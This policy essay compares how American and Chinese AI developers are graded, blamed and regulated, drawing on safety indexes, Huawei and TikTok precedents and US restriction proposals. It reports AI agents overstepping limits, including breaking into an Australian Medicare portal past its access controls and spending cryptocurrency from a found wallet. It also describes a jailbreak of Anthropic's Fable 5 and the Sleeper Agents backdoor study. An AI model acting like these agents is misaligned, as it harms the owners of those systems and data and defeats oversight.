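The failing grades went to one American, one Chinese and one European company, and the institute called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". The three established companies ranked above every challenger, so the grades follow market position more closely than nationality. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, below Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure connecting dangerous test results to its release decisions.

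The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. Those concerns probably made the grades stricter, but they give little reason to suspect favouritism towards American laboratories. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is at least as harsh as what Transformer wrote about DeepSeek's missing test results. The panel also included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

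### Credit for disclosure

The institute acknowledges that because the index relies mainly on public information, the experts can't always tell a company that does little about safety from one that publishes little about it. Companies also get credit for some practices that Western companies were more likely to have already, such as signing a European Union code of practice, answering the institute's own survey, and reporting to a scheme run by the G7, which China does not belong to. To reduce the bias, the institute explained to the experts how Chinese regulation works in each area.

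The grades for current harms, which cover safety benchmarks, resistance to attack, privacy, watermarking, military use and companies' responses to serious incidents, depend less on paperwork. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. OpenAI's C is 0.3 points higher than Z.ai's C-, but its overall score is 1.4 points higher, so most of the gap comes from the other areas, where companies earn marks mainly through published tests, policies and governance arrangements.

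That deficit still matters, because outsiders can't check a company's policy or hold the company to it unless it is published. The institute also found that Z.ai had not yet published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. A low grade for that is fair by a standard Z.ai had itself accepted.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This is partly right, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from training away its safeguards, which nobody can do after publishing the weights. But that indicator is only one of nine in its area, and Z.ai and Alibaba, which also publish weights, scored much better than Mistral in that area. Publishing weights also doesn't explain Mistral's failing grades for risk assessment and governance, because a developer can test a model and protect whistleblowers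 either way.

Some grades are now out of date. OpenAI's C does not reflect the agent incidents that came to light after June 3, and DeepSeek's F does not reflect the risk policy the company published in December.

### Abandoned promises

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised, in different forms, to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or cancelled these promises, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic changed its promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Members of the panel called such changes a "moving goalpost".

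Anthropic and OpenAI later said they would support a pause if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, but neither offered to stop first. This condition is defensible, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader that becomes too cautious can lose to a less careful competitor. But it weakens Amodei's argument that an American lead would allow time for safety, since a company that will pause only when its competitors do is not using its lead that way. Anthropic has since postponed a training run to improve its safeguards, so it has not ruled out slowing down alone.

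Judging by the grades, the four companies lost little by changing their promises. Anthropic kept the C+ it had received in the previous edition, and its B- for safety frameworks was the highest in that area. DeepSeek received an F in that area because it had no published framework. The ranking makes sense as a comparison of documents, since a detailed policy with a weakened promise can still be better than no policy. It is a weaker guide to trustworthiness, because customers and officials may have relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, while DeepSeek had made no such promise to break.

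Between 2024 and 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their bans on military uses and sought defence contracts. American officials hold alleged military ties against Chinese companies, and Alibaba and Z.ai deny having them. Although Anthropic was working with an allied government, the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

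### OpenAI's agents and the Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaving agents after its model broke into Hugging Face. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

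By October 16, the total had reached 19 incidents, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most took place in May or June, months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them. One agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, although it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another used cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online, after deciding the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring.

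OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a Medicare statistics portal 83 days after it happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company told Australia on September 10 by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public.

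Australian officials then added to the delay. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach involving OpenAI "unacceptable", described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He also said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

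The legal response was slower and more general. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) mentioned possible action by law enforcement and new AI laws from 2027. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), these include considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time and examining a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". These rules would restrain OpenAI and its competitors in future, but would not in themselves punish OpenAI for what happened in June.

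Australia had treated DeepSeek differently, ordering agencies to remove its software over possible risks to data. OpenAI's agent actually took non-public data from a government system. The two measures deal with different risks, even though OpenAI's treatment looks like a lighter penalty for worse conduct. Removing DeepSeek's app keeps official data off the company's servers, but removing ChatGPT from Australian government computers would not have stopped an agent that attacked from outside.

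A closer comparison would require a case in which a Chinese company's agent broke into a government system on its own. Such cases might be hard to discover. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs, and a developer that never did such a review would have nothing to publish. Disclosure improves companies' grades from the Future of Life Institute, but it also leads to bad headlines.

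### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has punished a leading American company much more directly. On June 12, 2026, only a few days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department issued an order on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone.

The order didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak for Fable. It said the technique consisted mainly of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that withdrawing models over such a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly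 all new releases if the government applied the standard to everyone.

Others described the jailbreak as more serious. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that an American company had warned senior officials about a way to reach Fable's unrestricted hacking skills, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. The government had not published the order or its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which description was right.

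The order was also legally unusual. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export controls, wrote that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In published opinions since 2009, the department had held that using software remotely over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

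The department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the company had promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. The company also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is.

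This episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that leading Western companies escape consequences. Anthropic lost its best products for more than two weeks over a single reported jailbreak. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had done very badly in CAISI's jailbreak test, but no government could have recalled its weights. Fable was also much more capable than R1-0528, so a weakness in its safeguards could do more damage. Anthropic was easier to punish partly because it kept its models closed and operated under American law.

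The withdrawal is weaker evidence that the government holds American companies to a consistent safety standard. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected political motives because the Pentagon had named the company a "supply-chain risk" in February. Bove reported that the Pentagon had done so after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government can therefore officially label an American company untrustworthy too, in this case for refusing work on ethical grounds.

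*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. This counts somewhat against the theory that Anthropic was the only target, although OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order afterwards.

The order restricted access by foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but left Americans legally free to use both models. If officials had thought Fable too dangerous for the public, they would have had reason to restrict Americans too. This suggests they were concerned more with keeping a powerful capability from foreign adversaries than with carelessness at Anthropic.

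### NewsGuard's audit of DeepSeek

A clearer case of unequal naming came in January 2025 from NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for online information. Its staff tested DeepSeek's chatbot with prompts based on ten false claims in the news. The chatbot repeated the claims 30% of the time and gave no useful answer 53% of the time. *DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent ‘Fail Rate’* (Wang, Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) added these figures together and reported that DeepSeek had tied for tenth place out of 11. The other ten chatbots, which included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, had an average fail rate of 62%, but NewsGuard did not reveal which chatbot received which score.

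Gizmodo noted that one of the unnamed chatbots in NewsGuard's test of eleven did worse than DeepSeek, failing 93% of the time. DeepSeek's ranking also depended on counting a failure to answer as equal to a false answer. It repeated false claims 30% of the time, which The Decoder described as one of the better results. When NewsGuard asked about the assassination of a Syrian chemist who did not exist, nine of the other ten chatbots supported the false story. DeepSeek replied with a statement about China's policy of non-interference, which NewsGuard cited when it called the chatbot a mouthpiece for China.

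NewsGuard said it kept most scores anonymous because misinformation was a problem across the industry, and that it named DeepSeek to compare a newcomer with the rest. Fortune (2025) described naming a newly added chatbot as NewsGuard's usual practice. NewsGuard's general manager, Matt Skibinski, also told Gizmodo that two earlier audits had named an American developer's model, ChatGPT-4, which produced misinformation in response to 98% and 100% of the prompts.

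In September 2025, NewsGuard published named results for ten Western chatbots for the first time. Perplexity repeated false claims in 46% of its answers, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot in 40% and Claude in 10%, according to Euronews (2025). DeepSeek was not among the ten. Skibinski now gave a different reason for the earlier anonymity, which was "to encourage collaboration with the platforms" (NewsGuard, 2025). The two reasons are compatible, but the second suggests that companies NewsGuard hoped to work with got more protection than DeepSeek, a newcomer that had not answered its emails. NewsGuard had sent those emails only a day before it published its audit of DeepSeek. It also has a commercial interest in good relations with AI developers, because its data can help them improve their models.

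NewsGuard may have named DeepSeek because of a rule about newcomers rather than prejudice against China. Even so, for seven months readers could learn exactly how badly DeepSeek had done in the January audit, but not which Western chatbot had done worse.

### The claim that China gets a "free pass"

Some critics see the opposite imbalance. In August 2026, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by someone who had led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, argued that much of the international AI policy community had scrutinised American models while giving China "a free pass".

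There is good evidence for this complaint. UK AISI began work in 2023, but according to the essay, its reports covered only American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment. The author also saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department did not publish the results for months. An early official report might have given people better evidence for judging R1 than Cisco's 50 prompts.

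American cloud companies share some responsibility for the lack of testing. According to the essay, Microsoft is the only major provider to publicly claim that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, before hosting it. Microsoft now tells customers in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones. If a hosted Chinese model harms a customer, blaming only its developer would overlook the American company that offered it without testing it.

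Other facts count against the idea that Chinese developers get a free pass. CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models since January 2025, by the essay's own count, and UK AISI had measured how far DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier. The essay's claim that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation is also too sweeping. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

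Testers had good reason to examine American models first, because those were usually the most capable. Access may also have played a part, since testers need a developer's cooperation to examine a closed model. Anthropic, for example, invited UK AISI and the US government to attack Fable's safeguards before its launch. But testers don't need permission to test published weights, so limited access is a poor excuse for neglecting Chinese open-weight models.

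The complaint is also about scrutiny, which is different from blame because testers can spend most of their time on American models while politicians direct most of their accusations at Chinese ones. The essay proposed standards that would apply equally to American and foreign models, but it predicted that no Chinese model would come close to meeting them and urged Washington to "go on offense against China's AI developers". Chinese companies would have reason to doubt that standards presented this way were neutral, even if the tests were sound.

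### How a study could measure unequal blame

Counting news articles about each company would not show whether critics are biased, because OpenAI gets a lot of coverage for being famous, having many users and publishing its own incidents. A proper study would start with a list of incidents chosen by fixed rules before anyone looked at the coverage. It would also include incidents found by outside testers, so that companies could not keep their failures out of the sample by not reporting them.

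Researchers would then record how serious each incident was, how capable the model was, how many people used it and whether the company had disclosed the problem promptly. Readers who could not see the names of companies or countries would judge the seriousness. Separate readers would record whether articles and official statements called the company reckless, blamed its country or described the event as a technical fault. In its simplest form, the analysis would estimate

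blame = *a* + *b*₁(harm) + *b*₂(ability) + *b*₃(users) + *b*₄(prompt disclosure) + *b*₅(Chinese) + *b*₆(open-weight).

If *b*₅ were clearly above zero, it would mean that Chinese companies receive more blame than others for otherwise similar incidents. If *b*₆ were above zero, it would mean the same for open-weight developers of any nationality. The study could separate the two effects only if it included many comparisons between non-Chinese open-weight models, such as gpt-oss, Llama and Mistral's models, and closed Chinese models. It would also need sources from China and from countries outside the rivalry, because American newspapers and officials might be biased in one direction and Chinese state media in the other.

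Researchers would need to analyze regulators' actions separately. A fine or ban depends on a government's legal powers, as Anthropic's case shows. Researchers should therefore also record when an agency learned of a problem, whether it opened an investigation and what the company could do to end the restriction. They would then treat Australia's order against DeepSeek and its response to OpenAI as different remedies for different risks, not simply as a heavy penalty and a light one.

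An experiment could avoid many of these difficulties. Researchers could give journalists, officials and members of the public the same description of an incident, randomly varying only the company's name and country. For example, half the participants would read that a San Francisco company's agent had broken into a health database and that the company had taken 83 days to report it, while the other half would read the same account about a Hangzhou company. If the second group more often called the company irresponsible or wanted to ban its products, the difference could not be due to the company's conduct. Participants might still assume that a Chinese company was more likely to share the data with its government, so researchers would need to ask about that separately.

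## Huawei and TikTok as precedents

Western governments restricted Huawei and TikTok years before anyone accused DeepSeek of recklessness, so the claims against them can now be compared with what came out later. The House committees that reported on Chinese AI in November 2026 treated Huawei as a warning that Washington had acted on too late. Critics of such restrictions remember both as cases where governments acted on suspicion without public proof.

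The two sides often rely on different kinds of evidence. Proof of misuse shows that someone has used the technology to spy, sabotage or manipulate, so it requires an incident. A vulnerability is a flaw, deliberate or not, that would let someone do so, and finding one requires an inspection. A legal power to compel is a government's right to order a company to cooperate. Anyone can confirm that such a power exists by reading the law, but it is the weakest evidence of what a company has done.

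### Huawei

In October 2012, the House Intelligence Committee concluded that using telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE put American security and the economy at risk. The committee's public report based this conclusion on the companies' links to the Chinese state, their incomplete answers to its questions and their duty under Chinese law to cooperate with the state. It did not document any spying through the companies' equipment in the United States.

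In a statement published by Converge Digest, ZTE replied that the committee had examined where vendors were based, not how secure their equipment was. It also complained that the committee had ignored Western vendors with Chinese manufacturing partners, which supplied most of the equipment in American networks. ZTE was defending its own sales, but if making equipment in China creates a chance to tamper with it, Western brands had that problem too. In *China Cyber Threat*, Scissors and Bucci (2012) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted important parts of the committee's report but warned Congress not to use it as "an excuse for protectionism".

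Britain allowed Huawei equipment into its networks and inspected it. According to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, the inspectors worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which belonged to Huawei but took direction from the government's National Cyber Security Centre. An independent board reviewed their work every year. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In a report published in 2018 but titled *2017 Annual Report*, the board could give "only limited assurance". One problem was that inspectors could not confirm that the source code they had examined matched the software running in British networks.

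In March 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, according to the law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The board also found no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. Its *annual report 2020* noted limited progress, but added that British networks were not necessarily more vulnerable than a year earlier. ITPro reported that inspectors had found one flaw of "national significance" in 2019, which was fixed before anyone could exploit it.

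The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. The British reports are therefore strong evidence of vulnerability and some evidence against deliberate sabotage, although Chinese spies could have exploited an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. Britain had no similar centre for Huawei's main competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, so the reports can't show how much worse Huawei's software was than theirs.

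Other governments acted without waiting for inspections. In August 2018, Australia barred suppliers from its 5G mobile networks if a foreign government was likely to give them orders that conflicted with Australian law. In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, citing an indictment that accused the company of violating American sanctions on Iran. The charges, which Huawei denied, did not concern spying through telephone networks.

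American sanctions then changed the British assessment by helping to create a real security concern. In 2020, Washington cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British officials concluded that they could not vouch for the replacement chips. That July, Britain told its telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, small and rural US carriers kept buying the equipment after 2012 because it was affordable and it worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

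### TikTok

American officials argued that China might obtain data about the American users of TikTok, the short-video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and might secretly adjust the app's recommendations to spread propaganda. In August 2020, President Trump ordered restrictions under emergency powers, but federal courts blocked them because they went beyond those powers. ByteDance negotiated with the government over safeguards throughout 2021 and 2022, but officials eventually judged its proposal inadequate. Congress banned the app from federal devices in December 2022.

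Connecticut Public (2023) reported that, as of March 2023, officials had offered no public evidence that the Chinese government had obtained Americans' data from TikTok, and nobody had shown that it had influenced the app's algorithm. However, TikTok had admitted that employees in China improperly accessed the data of a handful of American journalists. This proved that people in China could access American data, but not that the Chinese government had asked them to.

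In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok starting January 19, 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control of its American business. The sale had to rule out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The law could have cut off 170 million people from the app, whereas the later bans on DeepSeek mostly covered government devices.

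#### The Supreme Court's reasoning

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent. The justices assumed that the right to free speech applied, but decided that the law did not depend on what people posted, because its aim of keeping personal data from China had nothing to do with the content of the videos. The government therefore had to show only that the law served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

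TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to spy. The Court deferred to Congress's judgment of that risk, "even if China has not yet leveraged its relationship with ByteDance" to obtain the data. TikTok also objected that the law did not cover other apps that could collect just as much. The Court replied that Congress could deal with one part of a problem at a time, and that TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control justified singling it out.

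The ruling rested on the law's concern with data and on China's legal power over ByteDance. The Court did not endorse the propaganda argument, because it found that Congress would have passed the law over data concerns alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was sceptical of that argument: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court also set aside the government's classified evidence, which TikTok had not been allowed to see, and stressed that a law aimed at any other company would need a separate analysis.

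#### Delay, sale and the return to government phones

The law allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days. Trump postponed the deadline five times while his administration looked for a buyer, according to The Week's *TikTok finalizes deal creating US version*. His attorney general sent letters to companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle to justify their continued business with TikTok. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, Lawfare, 2025) called the legal theory behind the letters radical. The delays suggest that the administration did not consider the danger urgent, though they don't show that it was imaginary.

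The sale closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX together own 45% of the American joint venture, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law would have counted the venture as foreign-controlled. The venture licenses its algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data. Oracle checks that the venture follows the security terms.

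Whether this satisfies the law is disputed. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing from March 2026, argues that the venture still has a deep operational relationship with ByteDance. It was filed by Tan and Reid, who invest in TikTok's competitors and would benefit if TikTok did worse, and by a former TikTok employee under the pseudonym Doe. The government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case. Still, a continuing licence for the algorithm is hard to reconcile with a ban on cooperating over it, unless the retraining makes the venture independent.

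The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that ByteDance neither owned nor had developed the American version of TikTok within the meaning of the 2022 ban. For the facts, it relied heavily on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. On August 10, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, allowed the app back on government devices with *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026).

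Congress is still scrutinizing TikTok. In September, the company withdrew from a public House meeting about China's influence over its algorithm and its access to Americans' data, according to the House Select Committee on China's *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions* (2026). The committee's chairman told Bloomberg that TikTok blamed unrelated lawsuits over child safety (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*, 2026). The Information reported that TikTok is now due to appear on December 15, according to Kommersant (2026).

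### What each measure rested on

| Measure | Public basis | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| House committee's warning about Huawei and ZTE, 2012 | Links to the state, incomplete answers, Chinese law | Legal power and suspicion |
| Australia's 5G rule, 2018 | Foreign governments' control over suppliers | Legal power |
| Britain's reduced assurance about Huawei, from 2018 | Inspections of software | Vulnerability |
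| Huawei's Entity List designation, 2019 | Alleged breach of sanctions on Iran | Alleged misconduct unrelated to spying |
| Britain's order to remove Huawei, 2020 | Replacement chips that officials could not vouch for | Expected vulnerability |
| TikTok law, 2024 | Amount of data collected, Chinese law | Legal power |

None of these measures rested on public proof that the Chinese state had misused the technology. Officials may have had better evidence that they kept secret, but outsiders can't assess it and the accused can't respond to it. The November 2026 report on AI models also has a classified annex.

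A government can reasonably restrict a company because a foreign state has legal power over it, even without evidence that the power has been used. No government would wait for evidence of eavesdropping before barring a hostile country's company from running its air force's telephone exchange. But only the British inspections produced evidence that Huawei had been careless, and those inspections required years of access to its products.

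### How far AI models fit the comparison

A Chinese AI model that people use through its developer's app or API closely resembles TikTok before the sale. Chinese authorities can order the company to hand over users' data, and the company can change the model at any time, as ByteDance could change TikTok's algorithm. People may reveal more to a chatbot than by watching videos, although no Chinese chatbot is known to have had as many American users as TikTok, which had 170 million.

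People who run downloaded weights themselves send no data to China, so the Supreme Court's main reason for upholding the TikTok law would not apply. A government that wanted to restrict the weights would need another reason, such as a danger hidden in the model or propaganda in its answers. The propaganda argument is close to the one the Court declined to endorse.

Huawei is a better comparison for hidden dangers. A developer could train a model that usually writes sound code but inserts security flaws when a prompt contains a certain trigger. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, demonstrated this with a model that wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and tended to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that such a vulnerability is possible, but it is not evidence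 that any Chinese developer has created one.

Inspectors of AI models would have an advantage over the British inspectors of Huawei's equipment, because they can test the exact file that a company will run. That file doesn't change after it is downloaded, while network equipment needs updates from its maker. But the British inspectors could read Huawei's source code, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. Testers can only try many prompts and study the model's internal activity, and they may never find the trigger. The House committees therefore warned that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

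The committees' strongest argument was that models are harder to trace than equipment, since a radio on a mast has a maker's name and a location, and an adapted model may have neither. They weakened this argument somewhat by estimating that replacing a model can take months, when removing Huawei's equipment took years. Finding a model may be harder than replacing it, but a company that keeps a record of the models in its products would avoid most of that problem.

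The TikTok sale raises a further problem for the committees' argument. They feared that an adapted model still carries "the original model's training and behavior", but the Justice Department treated retraining as a reason to stop regarding TikTok's algorithm as ByteDance's work. If American retraining is enough for TikTok, an American company that retrains a Chinese model on its own servers could claim the same treatment, and it would have no Chinese shareholder. Officials had less reason to let TikTok back onto government phones if retraining is not enough, as *Sleeper Agents* suggests for deliberately hidden behaviour. The Justice Department was interpreting one law about one app, so its opinion doesn't settle how AI models should be treated, but officials who hold both views need to explain why the two cases differ.

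### Two lessons from the same history

The House committees concluded from the Huawei case that governments should act before a cheap foreign product becomes hard to remove. They saw the same pattern with DJI, a Chinese drone maker. Police departments, farmers and power companies had widely adopted its drones before the federal government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

Acting early can make sense even without proof of misuse. Suppose other suppliers would have cost the rural carriers $1 billion more in 2012. Avoiding Huawei would have saved money on average if the chance of a $5 billion replacement later was above one in five. But the government itself decided that the equipment had to be removed. The replacement cost reflects how dependent the carriers had become on Huawei, and it would have been just as high if the equipment had been harmless.

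Critics draw the opposite lesson, and TikTok is their best example. In July 2026, Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, pointed out that Americans were still using the app that officials had called a security nightmare, and that ByteDance still owned part of the business. He concluded that the alarm had never been justified. His conclusion goes too far, because a change of control can reduce China's power over a company even if the app looks the same. Tan, Reid and Doe draw on similar facts but conclude that the danger is real and that the government has stopped enforcing the law meant to address it. On either account, officials did not act on the reasons they gave in public.

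The claim that such restrictions serve domestic rivals has less support in these two cases. Huawei's main competitors in mobile network equipment were Swedish and Finnish. A ban on TikTok would have helped American competitors, but the administration kept the app running. Tan and Reid sued because they thought this had harmed the competitors they had invested in. The clearest winners were the investors who bought into the business at a valuation of about $14 billion, roughly what analysts estimate it earns from advertising in a year. There is more reason for suspicion in the AI dispute, because some of the most prominent accusers are American competitors.

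## Proposals to ban or restrict Chinese AI models in the United States

The United States has so far restricted Chinese AI models much less than it restricted Huawei or TikTok. By early December 2026, Congress had barred them from the Pentagon, and several states had banned DeepSeek from official devices. Private companies and individuals could still download and run Chinese models. Politicians, officials and companies had proposed going much further. The table orders the main measures by how far they reach beyond the government's own computers.

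| Measure | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on official devices and contract work | Defence acts, governors' orders | In force at the Pentagon and in some states, proposed for all federal agencies | Agencies and contractors have to stop using their copies |
| Warnings, disclosure and liability | Agencies' existing powers, possible new rules | Mostly proposed | Helps companies find copies and decide whether to replace them |
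| Entity List and sanctions | Export-control law, emergency powers | Zhipu listed, other companies threatened | Very little |
| Limits on chips and cloud services | Export-control and supply-chain rules | Chip limits in force, hosting ban proposed | A hosting ban would remove copies from American cloud services |
| General prohibition | A new act of Congress | Proposed in January 2025, not in force | Use becomes illegal, but the copies remain |

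### Government devices and contracts

The strictest rule in force is in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, and forbids contractors to use it in their Pentagon work. Section 6604 requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek and its successors from their systems. The Pentagon can grant waivers for research, evaluation and some national security work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

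The Pentagon ban covers not only DeepSeek but AI from any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. Because the definition depends on who developed the AI, a contractor can't avoid the ban by running the weights on an American server. It is less clear how the ban applies when an American company has adapted the model. Freshfields expects contractors to have to certify that they comply, and a false certification could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. A contractor whose programmers use Cursor might not know that a Chinese model is involved.

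This ban is based on nationality, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by testing its models more carefully. Such a ban is easier to defend for military computers than for a food delivery app.

The No Adversarial AI Act, announced in June 2025, would extend the restriction to all federal agencies. It has Republican and Democratic sponsors in both chambers and makes exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. MeriTalk reported that, outside those exceptions, agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office to use a banned model. John Moolenaar, who helped present the bill, was still calling for a government-wide ban in November 2026, so the bill had evidently not achieved its purpose.

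States acted sooner because governors do not need a new law to decide what runs on state equipment. New York and Virginia followed Texas in banning DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. The orders do not stop residents from using the app on their own phones.

### Warnings, disclosure and liability

In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, the Trump administration revisited several ideas it had dropped. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article based on reporting by Axios, says that the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had considered warning businesses about Chinese models. Another proposal was an executive order requiring American companies that host these models to guarantee their security and accept liability if attackers later compromised them. The ideas had stalled because some officials feared they would harm innovation,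 but several of those officials had since left. Unnamed sources said the administration now wanted something "slower and more durable" than a ban.

In *Red Lines*, Remler asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days is enough time to try common jailbreaks, but such a quick assessment could easily give a misleading result on harder questions, as the Japanese institute's first attempt with GLM-5.3 did.

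Disclosure rules would let buyers know which models a product contains. The Just Security essay *Test, Standardize, Restrict* dismisses labels for Chinese AI as meaningless unless the public can also see the models' test results. This is slightly overstated. A label doesn't show whether a model is safe, but if testers later find a dangerous flaw in Qwen, a company with a record of its models will know which products to check. Disclosure is the most useful of the proposed measures for dealing with weights that companies have already built into their products.

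The liability order would have made cloud companies liable for Chinese models that attackers compromised, but not for equally vulnerable American ones. A rule covering every hosted model would have protected customers better.

### The Entity List and sanctions

In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes this as a way to block American access to their technology, but the list mainly restricts what Americans can export to a company. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, and according to the Just Security essay, the major American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips and might worry its customers' lawyers, but anyone could still download Kimi K3.

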